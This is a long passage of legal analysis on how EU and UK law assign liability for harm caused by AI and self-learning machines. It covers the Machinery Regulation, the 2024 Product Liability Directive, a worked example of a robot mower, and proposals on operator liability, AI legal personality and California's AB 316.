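The European Union instructed the Commission to add the missing safeguards to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect its requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards once those are ready.

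Industry's main argument was that machinery law and AI law would impose duplicate requirements. CEMA, the association of European farm machinery manufacturers, had warned in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that learning systems would need outside validation under machinery law and then face additional requirements under AI law. According to Caroli, the European Parliament argued that the product sectors were already heavily regulated and that another layer of rules would add cost. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine.

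There was some overlap, but probably less than this suggests, because the AI Act already let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. The European Union's explanation of the amendment is inconsistent. It describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", but then justifies the carve-out by possible overlaps.

Some manufacturers also wanted more time under machinery law itself. The *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), a joint industry paper, warned that people might interpret the new provisions differently. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposed the request, said it would have delayed outside certification of AI systems until at least 24 months after the official guide covered the subject. CECIMO's later *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and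 Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked to delay only the cybersecurity provisions.

The July amendment did not postpone certification, but the manufacturers' complaint about uncertainty was fair. In April 2026, nine months before the regulation was due to apply, the Commission had still not published its first decision listing harmonized standards under it.

### The unions' claim of a gap

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* sets out ETUC's case against the carve-out. Its example is a forklift with a human driver and an AI emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the AI fails to recognize the person, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. ETUC fears the Commission will carry over a weaker version of the safeguards, and argues that voluntary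 standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

ETUC also claims that the Machinery Regulation contains "no equivalent AI-specific obligations". The regulation's text supports only part of that claim.

| Subject | What the Machinery Regulation requires | Equivalent to the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and bias | A description of the data, where appropriate | No, because it sets no standard for their quality |
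| Cybersecurity | Protection against corruption and foreseeable attacks | Largely |
| Records | One year of data on safety decisions, for self-evolving machines | Largely, for those machines |
| Human oversight | Means to stop and correct the machine, and limits on remote supervision | Partly, with nothing on automation bias |
| Quality management | A full system only if the manufacturer chooses that route to certification | Partly |
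| Monitoring and incidents | Sample tests when appropriate, and reports on dangerous machines that break the rules | Partly, with no general duty to report serious accidents |

So the regulation does contain duties specific to AI, and ETUC itself had earlier defended its "AI provisions" against delay. The claim is strongest on training data. A model trained mostly on standing adults in bright vests may miss a worker crouching in dark clothes. The Machinery Regulation addresses this only by requiring that errors in a control system's logic not lead to danger. That rule is demanding, but it does not require the manufacturer to look for such gaps in the data.

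ETUC also describes a two-year limbo that began with the carve-out, but the delay until 2 August 2028 comes from the general postponement of the AI Act's duties, which also applies to other products such as medical devices. Machinery will have some AI rules of its own 18 months before that date. The carve-out will create a further gap only if the Commission is late or carries over too little of the AI Act.

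The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out the oversight duties of employers and other deployers. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds manufacturers and sellers, and leaves member states free to set rules that protect workers who use machines.

ETUC's forklift may fall outside both sets of safeguards. If its brake runs on a locked model built into an ordinary forklift, and "self-evolving" covers only learning after sale, the brake needs no outside certification and the duty to record safety decisions does not apply. The brake would probably not have been high-risk under the AI Act either, because that category depends on the product requiring an outside assessment. The Commission's new rules will cover only high-risk AI, so they would not apply to this brake even if the Commission copied every safeguard.

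## The EU Product Liability Directive and products that keep learning

Safety law such as the Machinery Regulation sets out how manufacturers must keep a learning machine under control, but it does not entitle injured people to compensation. In the EU, their claims rest mainly on product liability law, which changes on 9 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps strict liability for defective products and still requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but it changes the rules on timing and proof that made it hard to sue over self-learning products.

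The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old rules covered only products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May. Victims generally have ten years from a product's first sale to sue, so courts will apply both sets of rules well into the 2030s.

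Member states and Northern Ireland have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, according to Mondaq. Because a directive binds states rather than companies, victims in a state that misses the deadline will have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. With few exceptions, states may not make the rules stricter or looser.

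### Software becomes a product

*Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity, but it was unclear whether this included software. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, recounts that lawyers long treated the floppy disk or CD as the product, but that argument no longer worked once people downloaded their programs. The new directive lists software as a product however it is supplied, even if it runs on the developer's servers. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

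For a physical product such as a robot lawnmower, the change mainly clarifies whom the victim can sue. If the mower's manufacturer bought a defective image model from another company, the victim can claim the full sum from either company. The directive also treats certain digital services as components. A server that plans the mower's route counts as a component if the mower cannot navigate without it and the manufacturer controls the connection.

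The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, though a manufacturer that builds such software into a mower is liable for it. It also excludes information. Under the old rules, the European Court of Justice held that bad medical advice did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. Wagner would treat an app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms the same way. Unlike a mower, which causes physical damage directly, an AI system that only gives advice will be hard to place on either side of this boundary, because the system is software and its answer is information.

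### A mower that learns to cut closer

Suppose a family buys a self-learning mower in April 2027. On delivery it stays 30 cm away from anything it recognizes as an obstacle. The owner marks the uncut strips in the app, and the mower learns to cut closer. By June 2029 it leaves only 5 cm. A four-year-old from next door is sitting beside a flower bed when the mower passes and cuts the child's foot.

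If a family across the street bought the same model in November 2026 and had an identical accident, the 1985 rules would apply to their mower.

Under those rules, the child's parents can easily prove the injury. Proving the defect is harder because the 1985 directive gives them no right to see the manufacturer's records, although national procedure may. The court must also consider when the manufacturer put the mower into circulation. To use the later-defect defence, the manufacturer has to show only that the defect probably did not exist at that time. It has good evidence of this because the mower kept a distance of 30 cm when it left the factory.

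As with the mower that learned to ignore toes, the parents' best reply is that the learning rule was defective from the start, here because it had no lower limit. The development-risk defence seems weak against this argument, since an engineer could have noticed the missing limit in 2026 by reading the code. The parents might therefore win under the old rules, but only if they can get evidence about the learning rule and persuade the court to treat it as the defect.

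### Manufacturer's control

For the mower sold in 2027, the court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the mower's safety. If the manufacturer still controls the mower after the sale, the relevant time is when the mower leaves that control, rather than the day of sale.

A manufacturer has control if it supplies or modifies parts of the product after sale, including software, or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company, even if it never does so. If the mower's manufacturer could still send updates in June 2029, the court can presumably assess the mower as it was on the day of the accident, with its 5 cm margin.

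Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, sums up the principle as "liability follows control". The 1985 rules assumed that a manufacturer lost its influence over a product once it left the factory, after which the buyer might neglect it or wear it out. Wireless updates now let manufacturers keep that influence. Software also shifts decisions from the user to the company that wrote it, as when a driver becomes a passenger. Wagner wants that company to bear the cost of accidents because it chooses between safer and cheaper designs.

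A manufacturer does not consent to an added component just by making the connection technically possible or by recommending a brand. Izquierdo Grau (2026) reports in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* that Wagner has also argued that the later date should apply only to software. On that view, a court would judge the mower's blade guard as it was in 2027 and the mower's learned behaviour as it was in 2029.

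It is less clear when the manufacturer's control ends. If the manufacturer shut down its update server in 2028, it might argue that its responsibility for the mower's learning ended then. The directive's preamble suggests otherwise. It treats software, and specifically mentions machine-learning algorithms, as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it. The parents could also argue that a mower with no limit on its learning was already defective when the server shut down. If a shutdown ended the manufacturer's responsibility, manufacturers would have a reason to stop supporting their products early.

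### The two defences

The later-defect defence survives, but the manufacturer cannot use it if the defect is due to any of the following within its control:

- software, including updates
- a related digital service
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification.

The first item already rules out the defence for the mower. The manufacturer supplied the learning software that shrank the margin, so it cannot rely on the margin having been safe in 2027.

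The third item seems to conflict with the directive's preamble, which states that the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Wagner calls this statement a mystery, because a company that has to pay for the consequences of a missing update effectively has a duty to supply it. Victims still cannot use the directive to demand the update itself.

The new directive also keeps the development-risk defence. To use it, the manufacturer must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a small company cannot plead that it had not read the research. The 1985 directive considered only knowledge accessible on the day of sale. The new one adds knowledge that becomes accessible while the manufacturer still controls the product. If a university published tests in 2028 showing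 that such mowers learned to come dangerously close to people, the manufacturer would probably lose the defence for an accident in 2029.

The wording leaves some doubt about this, because it refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, and a manufacturer might claim the right to choose the earlier date. The preamble does not settle the point, since one passage mentions only the period of control, which favours the parents, but another repeats the "or".

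This defence is one of the few points on which member states' laws may differ. States can keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new laws excluding it for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it. A state could therefore remove the defence for self-learning machines.

### When learning amounts to a new product

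A product that someone has substantially modified counts as new. Safety law decides which modifications are substantial, and the Machinery Regulation has its own test, which would apply to the mower. Where safety law has no test, a modification is substantial under the directive if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

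The European Union accepts in the preamble that an AI system's continuous learning can cause such a modification. The product then counts as placed on the market when the change occurs. This partly solves the problem of the self-learning forklift, which could change without anyone modifying it. Under liability law, the manufacturer cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that the danger arose after sale.

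The date also matters because a substantial modification restarts the ten-year time limit for claims. A victim who has not started proceedings loses the claim ten years after the product's first sale, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. But a mower that moves a few millimetres closer each week has no obvious day on which it became a new product. The general test could also favour careless manufacturers in one case and penalize them in another. If a manufacturer foresaw the learning in its risk assessment, the learning is not a substantial modification and liability ends after ten years, but a manufacturer that failed to foresee it faces a longer period.

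Izquierdo Grau considers a fixed ten-year limit unsuitable for products that keep changing and would start the period only when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which starts the period on the date of sale. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, had proposed removing the limit for damage caused by machine learning unless the manufacturer proved that the defect existed at sale, but lawmakers did not adopt the proposal. The limit may rarely matter for mowers, since few owners will keep one for ten years, but it could matter for lifts or industrial robots.

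### Evidence and presumptions

Once the parents have sued and shown that their claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has. For the mower, this could include the learning logs, earlier versions of the model and safety test results. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also order the manufacturer to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Manufacturers can also request evidence from victims.

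The new directive also allows a court to presume what the parents cannot prove directly.

| What the victim can show | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
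| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The parents will probably not succeed by arguing that the mower obviously malfunctioned. The European Union's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. The mower did what it had learned to do, so the manufacturer can deny that it malfunctioned.

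The second row is more useful to the parents. If they showed that the mower broke the Machinery Regulation's rule against dangerous learning, or lacked the recording function that the regulation requires, the court would have to presume a defect. But manufacturers need to keep the recordings for only one year. If the parents wait 14 months before consulting a lawyer, the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted the recordings, and being unable to produce them would not count as a failure to disclose evidence.

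The last row of the table could then help the parents. Many national courts demand a high degree of probability, but here the parents only have to show that a defect is likely. They must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but they need not prove that difficulty or explain how the AI works. The directive does not define "likely", so courts in different countries may set different thresholds.

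### A refused update and a retrained mower

Suppose in March 2029 the manufacturer offers an update that fixes the minimum distance at 20 cm. The owner refuses it because the uncut strips would return. The manufacturer is not responsible for the lack of an update that the owner chose not to install. The parents can reply that the danger came from the learning software the manufacturer supplied, and that the refused update was only a missed chance to correct it. They might add that the mower should have stopped working until someone installed a safety update. The update alone does not prove the earlier version was defective, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

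The owner's refusal does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the neighbours' child. Both directives allow a reduction only for the fault of the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible, and the owner is neither. After paying, the manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the owner under national law. If the mower had cut the owner's foot instead, the court could reduce or refuse compensation. The child's behaviour is also unlikely to reduce the manufacturer's liability, because foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children.

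In another version, a garden company retrains the mower without the manufacturer's consent and sells it second-hand. If the retraining is a substantial modification, the garden company becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability only by proving one of the defences, for example that the accident was caused by a part it did not change, such as a loose blade guard. The original manufacturer can argue that the defect arose later through software outside its control. The parents might still argue that the mower was defective from the start because it let anyone remove a safety limit.

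The result changes if the manufacturer authorized the garden company to retrain mowers, because the new software is then within the manufacturer's control. It also changes if a neighbour retrained the mower as a favour, because a neighbour who does not supply mowers commercially is not a manufacturer. The parents would then need a fault-based claim.

| Facts | 1985 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
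| Manufacturer can still send updates | Court considers the mower at sale, and the later-defect defence is available | Court can consider the mower at the accident, and the defence fails |
| Owner refused an update | Manufacturer keeps the defence, but the refusal does not reduce the child's compensation | Manufacturer is probably still liable for its learning software, in full |
| Company retrained and resold the mower without consent | Parents may have to prove that the company was careless | Company is liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial |

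### What to compare learned behaviour with

None of this settles when learned behaviour is a defect. An injury alone does not prove that a mower is defective, because even a safe mower may occasionally injure someone. Both directives refer to the safety that people are entitled to expect, but few people have a precise idea of how close a robot may come to a child.

Scholars disagree about what to compare the product with. In Izquierdo Grau's account, Atienza Navarro would ask whether the ability to learn makes the activity substantially less risky than when a person does it. Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro would ask whether the manufacturer could have avoided or reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative. A court could also compare the mower with other robot mowers.

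These tests can produce different results for the same mower. Suppose a careful person with an ordinary mower causes ten serious injuries per million hours of mowing, rival robots cause four, and this mower causes three. With a fixed minimum distance, it would cause one. The mower passes the comparisons with a person and with rivals, but the manufacturer could have prevented two of the three injuries by fixing the minimum distance.

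Whether it should have done so depends on the cost. Over 1,000 hours of use, the fixed distance would prevent 0.002 injuries per mower. If an injury costs €50,000, that saves €100 per mower. If the fix costs €2 and leaves a few strips of grass uncut, omitting it is difficult to defend.

Comparing a product with a careful person is easy to understand, but an average can hide mistakes that no careful person would make, as when Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian. Comparing it with rival products works badly if the whole market is unsafe, and under the directive, a better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect. The reasonable-alternative test deals with both problems, but the parents need an expert to design the alternative. The test also resembles the risk-utility test in the Key Largo trial and brings back some of the questions about a manufacturer's care that strict liability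 was supposed to avoid.

Wagner accepts this consequence. He thinks nobody can decide how much safety the public may expect without weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. Germany's highest civil court takes this approach to design defects, while France's has refused to weigh the risks of medicines against their benefits. The new directive does not specify which approach courts must use, so the same mower could be defective in one country and not in another.

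The reasonable-alternative test seems to fit learned behaviour best. The European Union writes in the directive's preamble that people can expect a product's algorithms to be designed "to prevent hazardous product behaviour", which suggests looking at what the designer could have done. But the next sentence of the preamble is stricter.

### The objection that nobody could have foreseen it

That sentence provides that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers can object that this makes them liable for harm they could not foresee. They have never seen the garden, did not mark the uncut strips, and cannot test everything that owners might teach a mower. Wagner gives this objection some legal support. He reads the definition of defect as covering only harm that a manufacturer could reasonably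 have foreseen, because the definition refers to foreseeable use and the defences depend on what it was possible to discover.

Izquierdo Grau replies that an autonomous decision by the product does not excuse the manufacturer. Developers train a product to follow certain patterns, which limits how much of its later behaviour is unexpected. He also distinguishes learning from unexpected behaviour, since a product that has learned nothing can still malfunction in surprising ways. His argument is less convincing where he equates self-learning products with generative AI. Most generative models do not keep learning once in use, and a mower that only adjusts its cutting distance is self-learning without generating anything.

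The two positions are closer than they look if foreseeability refers to the kind of danger rather than the exact accident. Although the manufacturer could not foresee this flower bed or this child, it could foresee that owners would want shorter strips of grass, that a mower rewarded for cutting closer would do so, and that children sit on lawns. It could have set a minimum distance without knowing anything else about the garden. On this reading, the preamble's sentence mainly prevents a manufacturer from treating its own choice of an open-ended learning rule as something outside its control.

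Some harder cases will remain where a product learns something dangerous that no reasonable limit would have prevented. Anyone who sees liability mainly as insurance would still make the manufacturer pay. Wagner traces this view to the American judge Roger Traynor and Hans-Claudius Taschner, the official responsible for the 1985 directive. A manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas bearing it alone may ruin a family. At three injuries per million hours, the mower's manufacturer would have to add about €150 to the price of each machine, or €50 if it built in the minimum distance. But this would make manufacturers liable for every accident, and both directives require a defect.

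The reply also has a drawback, because a manufacturer that cannot predict what its mowers will learn may have trouble finding affordable insurance and may instead sell a locked model that does not learn after sale. A locked mower would leave some edges untidy, which seems acceptable for the sake of safety, but the loss would be greater with a medical device that could have adapted to a patient.

### Who can claim, and for what

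Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, whether the accident happens at home or at work. A warehouse worker injured by a self-learning forklift can therefore claim, and can ask a court for recordings that only the authorities can obtain under machinery law.

The directive also covers damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes. Neighbours can claim if the mower wrecks their greenhouse, but a golf club cannot claim for a ruined green. The 1985 directive excluded the first 500 European currency units of property damage and let states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The new directive drops both limits. It also covers the loss of data that people do not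 use professionally. Wagner expects this to have little practical effect, because people can often restore lost files and the loss of family photographs is mostly sentimental.

Financial loss alone, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not give rise to a claim under the Directive. If a hiring system rejects someone because of their origin, or a software agent spends someone's savings by mistake, that person has to rely on other law. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, so two children with the same injury may receive different amounts in different member states.

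If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the parents can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. If neither exists in the EU, they can sue the company that stored and shipped the mower. A shop is liable if it fails to identify a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. None of them can exclude liability in the terms of sale.

### The Law Commission's proposals for Great Britain

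The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 rules. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published provisional proposals to replace many of those rules. According to its *Product liability* page, the Commission invites comments until 14 January 2027 and plans to publish a final report late that year. The government does not have to follow the report's recommendations.

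Many of the Law Commission's proposals resemble the EU's. Software and AI systems would be products, victims could claim for lost data, and a substantial modification by a producer would restart the ten-year limit. The Commission also asks whether AI models, as well as complete systems, should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026).

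Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) explains that a manufacturer that made or authorized certain changes, or failed to supply updates, could not use the later-defect defence. The development-risk defence would remain, with a clarification that the standard is accessible knowledge. The British wording of this defence was disputed in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), where the European Court of Justice rejected a complaint that Britain had implemented the defence incorrectly.

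The Law Commission goes further than the EU on the meaning of defect. It proposes seven principles, any one of which would show that a product was not safe enough. One applies if the manufacturer could reasonably have removed or reduced the risk without compromising the product's benefits. Another applies if the product was materially riskier than others that offered comparable benefits. These correspond to two of the tests in the scholars' dispute, and a victim could rely on either. The mower in the example would fail the first test and pass the second. Mondaq objects that such alternatives would make defects easier to prove and are hard to reconcile with the existing test, which requires a court to consider all the circumstances.

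The most original proposal concerns cases that are exceptionally hard to prove. The victim would need an arguable case based on facts that are not fanciful. According to Mondaq, the manufacturer could then accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50% of the full amount, which the court could adjust. If it contested the defect instead, the court would presume that the defect existed unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

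Suppose the injured child's damages are £200,000 and the manufacturer would spend £40,000 contesting the defect. Accepting the defect would cost £100,000. If the manufacturer thought it had a 20% chance of losing, contesting would cost £80,000 on average, so it would contest. At a 60% chance, contesting would cost £160,000 on average, so it would accept. The two options would cost the same at a 30% chance of losing.

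The mechanism would therefore resolve uncertain cases quickly, but it could undercompensate victims with strong cases. A manufacturer with a 90% chance of losing would gladly pay half the compensation, unless the court raised the percentage. The EU's approach requires more from victims, who must show that the defect is likely, but they receive full compensation if the manufacturer cannot rebut the presumption.

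A British victim would also get less help with proving causation. The Law Commission has asked for views on a presumption of a causal link but has not proposed one. If the mower's manufacturer accepted the defect but argued that the child had cut the foot on a garden tool, the parents would still have to prove that the mower caused the injury.

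## Liability for harm that no person directly caused

Compensation under the new EU directive requires a defect, while a fault-based claim requires that someone was careless. Some accidents may involve neither. Suppose a delivery company runs 1,000 robots on city pavements. The manufacturer supplies and updates their software, and shops load the robots and can stop them from a screen. One robot swerves around a dog and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks her hip. Experts find no defect, and nobody broke a rule. The manufacturer, the delivery company and the shop could each argue that the machine acted on its own.

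Air Canada has argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not applied before the flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay $812.02. The tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a state bill, recounts the case from a BBC report.

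That case was easy because Air Canada had chosen the chatbot to answer its customers and could have checked the answers against its own policy. The pedestrian, however, never dealt with any of the companies behind the robot. Lawmakers and lawyers have suggested five ways to handle claims like hers: making the operator pay regardless of fault, helping victims prove fault, treating the AI as a legal person, barring defendants from blaming the AI, or relying on ordinary negligence law.

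### Strict liability for the operator

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies advised the European Commission to make some operators strictly liable. The group argued that people exposed to similar dangers should have similar protection, and many countries already impose strict liability for cars. It did not think a technology's novelty alone justified strict liability.

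The proposal covered machines that typically threaten significant harm in places open to others, such as driverless cars, drones, and delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. In the group's example, a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory leaves the building after its sensors malfunction and runs into a passer-by. Under the proposal, the passer-by would not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless. The injured pedestrian could claim on the same basis. The child hurt by the robot lawnmower probably could not, because the group excluded most smart home appliances. The group also doubted that strict liability suited stationary surgical and industrial robots, since contracts or workers' compensation already protect most of the people near them.

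Deciding who counts as the operator was harder. The group described two kinds of operator. The front-end operator mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, while the back-end operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. The delivery company is a front-end operator because it chooses the robots' routes and hours, and the manufacturer is a back-end operator because its updates determine how the robots swerve. Strict liability would fall on whichever operator had more control over the risk.

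If a delivery robot swerves badly, the liable operator seems to be the manufacturer, but it could also be the delivery company, which sent the robot down a crowded street. A victim should not have to settle that question before claiming compensation, so the group wanted lawmakers to name the liable operator in advance. For cars at automation Levels 4 and 5, for example, it could be the company that runs the driving system and enters the car in a national register.

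The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a draft regulation attached, spared victims this problem differently, by making each operator liable for the full sum. The pedestrian could claim everything from the delivery company, which could then recover part of it from the other operators in proportion to their control over the risk. If one operator could not pay, the others would cover the shortfall. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25.

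Strict liability would have applied only to high-risk systems on an official list. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every update. Neither group could have avoided liability by arguing that the AI's autonomous activity caused the harm.

The draft regulation limited compensation for deaths and injuries to €2 million per accident. If a driverless bus injured ten people who each lost €1 million, each would receive €200,000 under it and would need another claim, such as one for a defective product, to recover the rest.

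Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, object that the group's division between high and low risk lacks clear criteria, and that AI is too varied for a single liability regime. They would write separate rules for each type of product, as lawmakers have done for drones. The Parliament's list would have made the division clearer, but a new kind of robot would have stayed off it until the Commission added it, and each addition would have taken six months to come into force. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) raises the concern that strict liability may be disproportionate for ordinary people who use a high-risk system. This concern hardly applies to a company with 1,000 robots.

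### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Parliament's draft was only a recommendation, and the Commission did not adopt its plan for strict operator liability. In September 2022 it instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have left the question of who was liable to national law but made fault-based claims easier to bring. According to Verfassungsblog, a court could have ordered a company to disclose technical documents if a claim was plausible, even before the victim sued. Once the victim had established the other elements of the claim, including fault, the court would have presumed the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the link was excessively difficult to prove.

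This would have helped the pedestrian if, for example, the delivery company had carelessly skipped six months of updates but she could not show that an update would have prevented the swerve. It would not have given her compensation if nobody had been careless.

The proposal also had a gap where people supervise AI. According to its preamble, it did not cover damage caused by a human assessment when the AI had only given information or advice. A patient whose nurse accepted a pump's wrong recommendation might therefore have been unable to rely on the directive, even though experiments show that people often accept such advice. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts could have narrowed this exception by not counting a decision as a human assessment if the AI had substantially shaped it.

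In February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It confirmed the withdrawal that July (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said member states would have applied the rules differently. Industry groups called the withdrawal a "positive and welcome development", according to HR Policy Global's *EU*. Axel Voss, the German centre-right politician who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach", according to the law firm Wiggin.

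Virkkunen's objection was reasonable, because the proposal left the definition of fault to each country. But withdrawing the proposal also leaves the differences between national laws in place. A regulation would have met the objection better, because it would apply directly in every member state.

The dispute returned in September 2026, when Voss and three other members of the Parliament called for an AI Liability Act, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*. During a debate in October, the Commission's Jozef Síkela blamed the directive's failure on "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in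 *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had answered that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. He is right about the fines, but the Product Liability Directive now gives physically injured people much of the help in proving their claims that they would have had under the withdrawn proposal. The withdrawal matters more to those whose claims the directive excludes, such as businesses and victims of discrimination. It also matters when the careless party is an operator rather than a manufacturer.

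### Legal personality for AI

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots, possibly an "electronic personality". Companies have legal personality, which lets them own property, sign contracts and be sued. If a delivery robot had it too, a pedestrian it injured could sue the robot.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies objected to legal personality for robots because a robot can pay compensation only if someone gives it money or insurance. Suppose the robot had €50,000 and the pedestrian had lost €200,000. She would try to recover the other €150,000 from the people who profit from the robot, and they would argue that only the robot was liable. If they succeeded, legal personality would cap her compensation at €50,000. If the robot had enough insurance to pay her in full, she would be no better off than with a claim against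 an insured operator.

One advantage of giving the robot its own fund is that a victim could claim compensation from a single source even if ten companies had contributed to the accident. But lawmakers can achieve this by attaching compulsory insurance to the robot, as the European Parliament suggested exploring in 2020. By then, Parliament had concluded that legal personality for robots was unnecessary.

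Legal personality for AI systems is still under discussion. Bertolini and Episcopo criticize the expert group for ruling it out so completely. The Law Commission raised it for some AI systems, but did not recommend it, in a 2025 discussion paper mentioned in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. Personality may not help the victims of a system whose operator nobody can trace, because an operator who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to leave the system with enough money to pay them.

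### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant "may not assert" that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the ...". The bill leaves the rest of liability law unchanged.

The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared that courts might read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The final text expressly allows such evidence.

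| Argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The robot chose to swerve by itself, so we did not cause the injury | No |
| The dog's lead tripped her before the robot reached her | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of swerve | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The delivery company had disabled the speed limit | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |
| She stepped in front of the robot while looking at her phone | Yes, as evidence of her own fault |

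A skilled lawyer can recast much of the barred argument, that the robot acted autonomously, as the allowed argument that no reasonable engineer would have predicted what it did. The distinction is still useful because the allowed argument requires evidence about what engineers knew and tested, while the barred one would excuse a manufacturer that had tested nothing.

The law may change few verdicts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the barred defence, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. A pedestrian who can show neither a defect nor carelessness would lose in California too. The law's main value is to stop courts from gradually accepting the argument Air Canada tried.

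### Ordinary negligence law in England

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, thinks English law can handle most of these cases without new legislation. It published a draft statement in January 2026 and the final version on 7 July, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, though lawyers expect it to influence them. The taskforce's job is to promote the use of English law for new technology, so it may be inclined to find that law adequate.

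Where no contract governs the harm, the main route is negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not meet the required standard, and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker summarizes how the taskforce applies this test. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. The manufacturer of the delivery robot would therefore be more likely to be liable than a company that supplied a general vision model for it.

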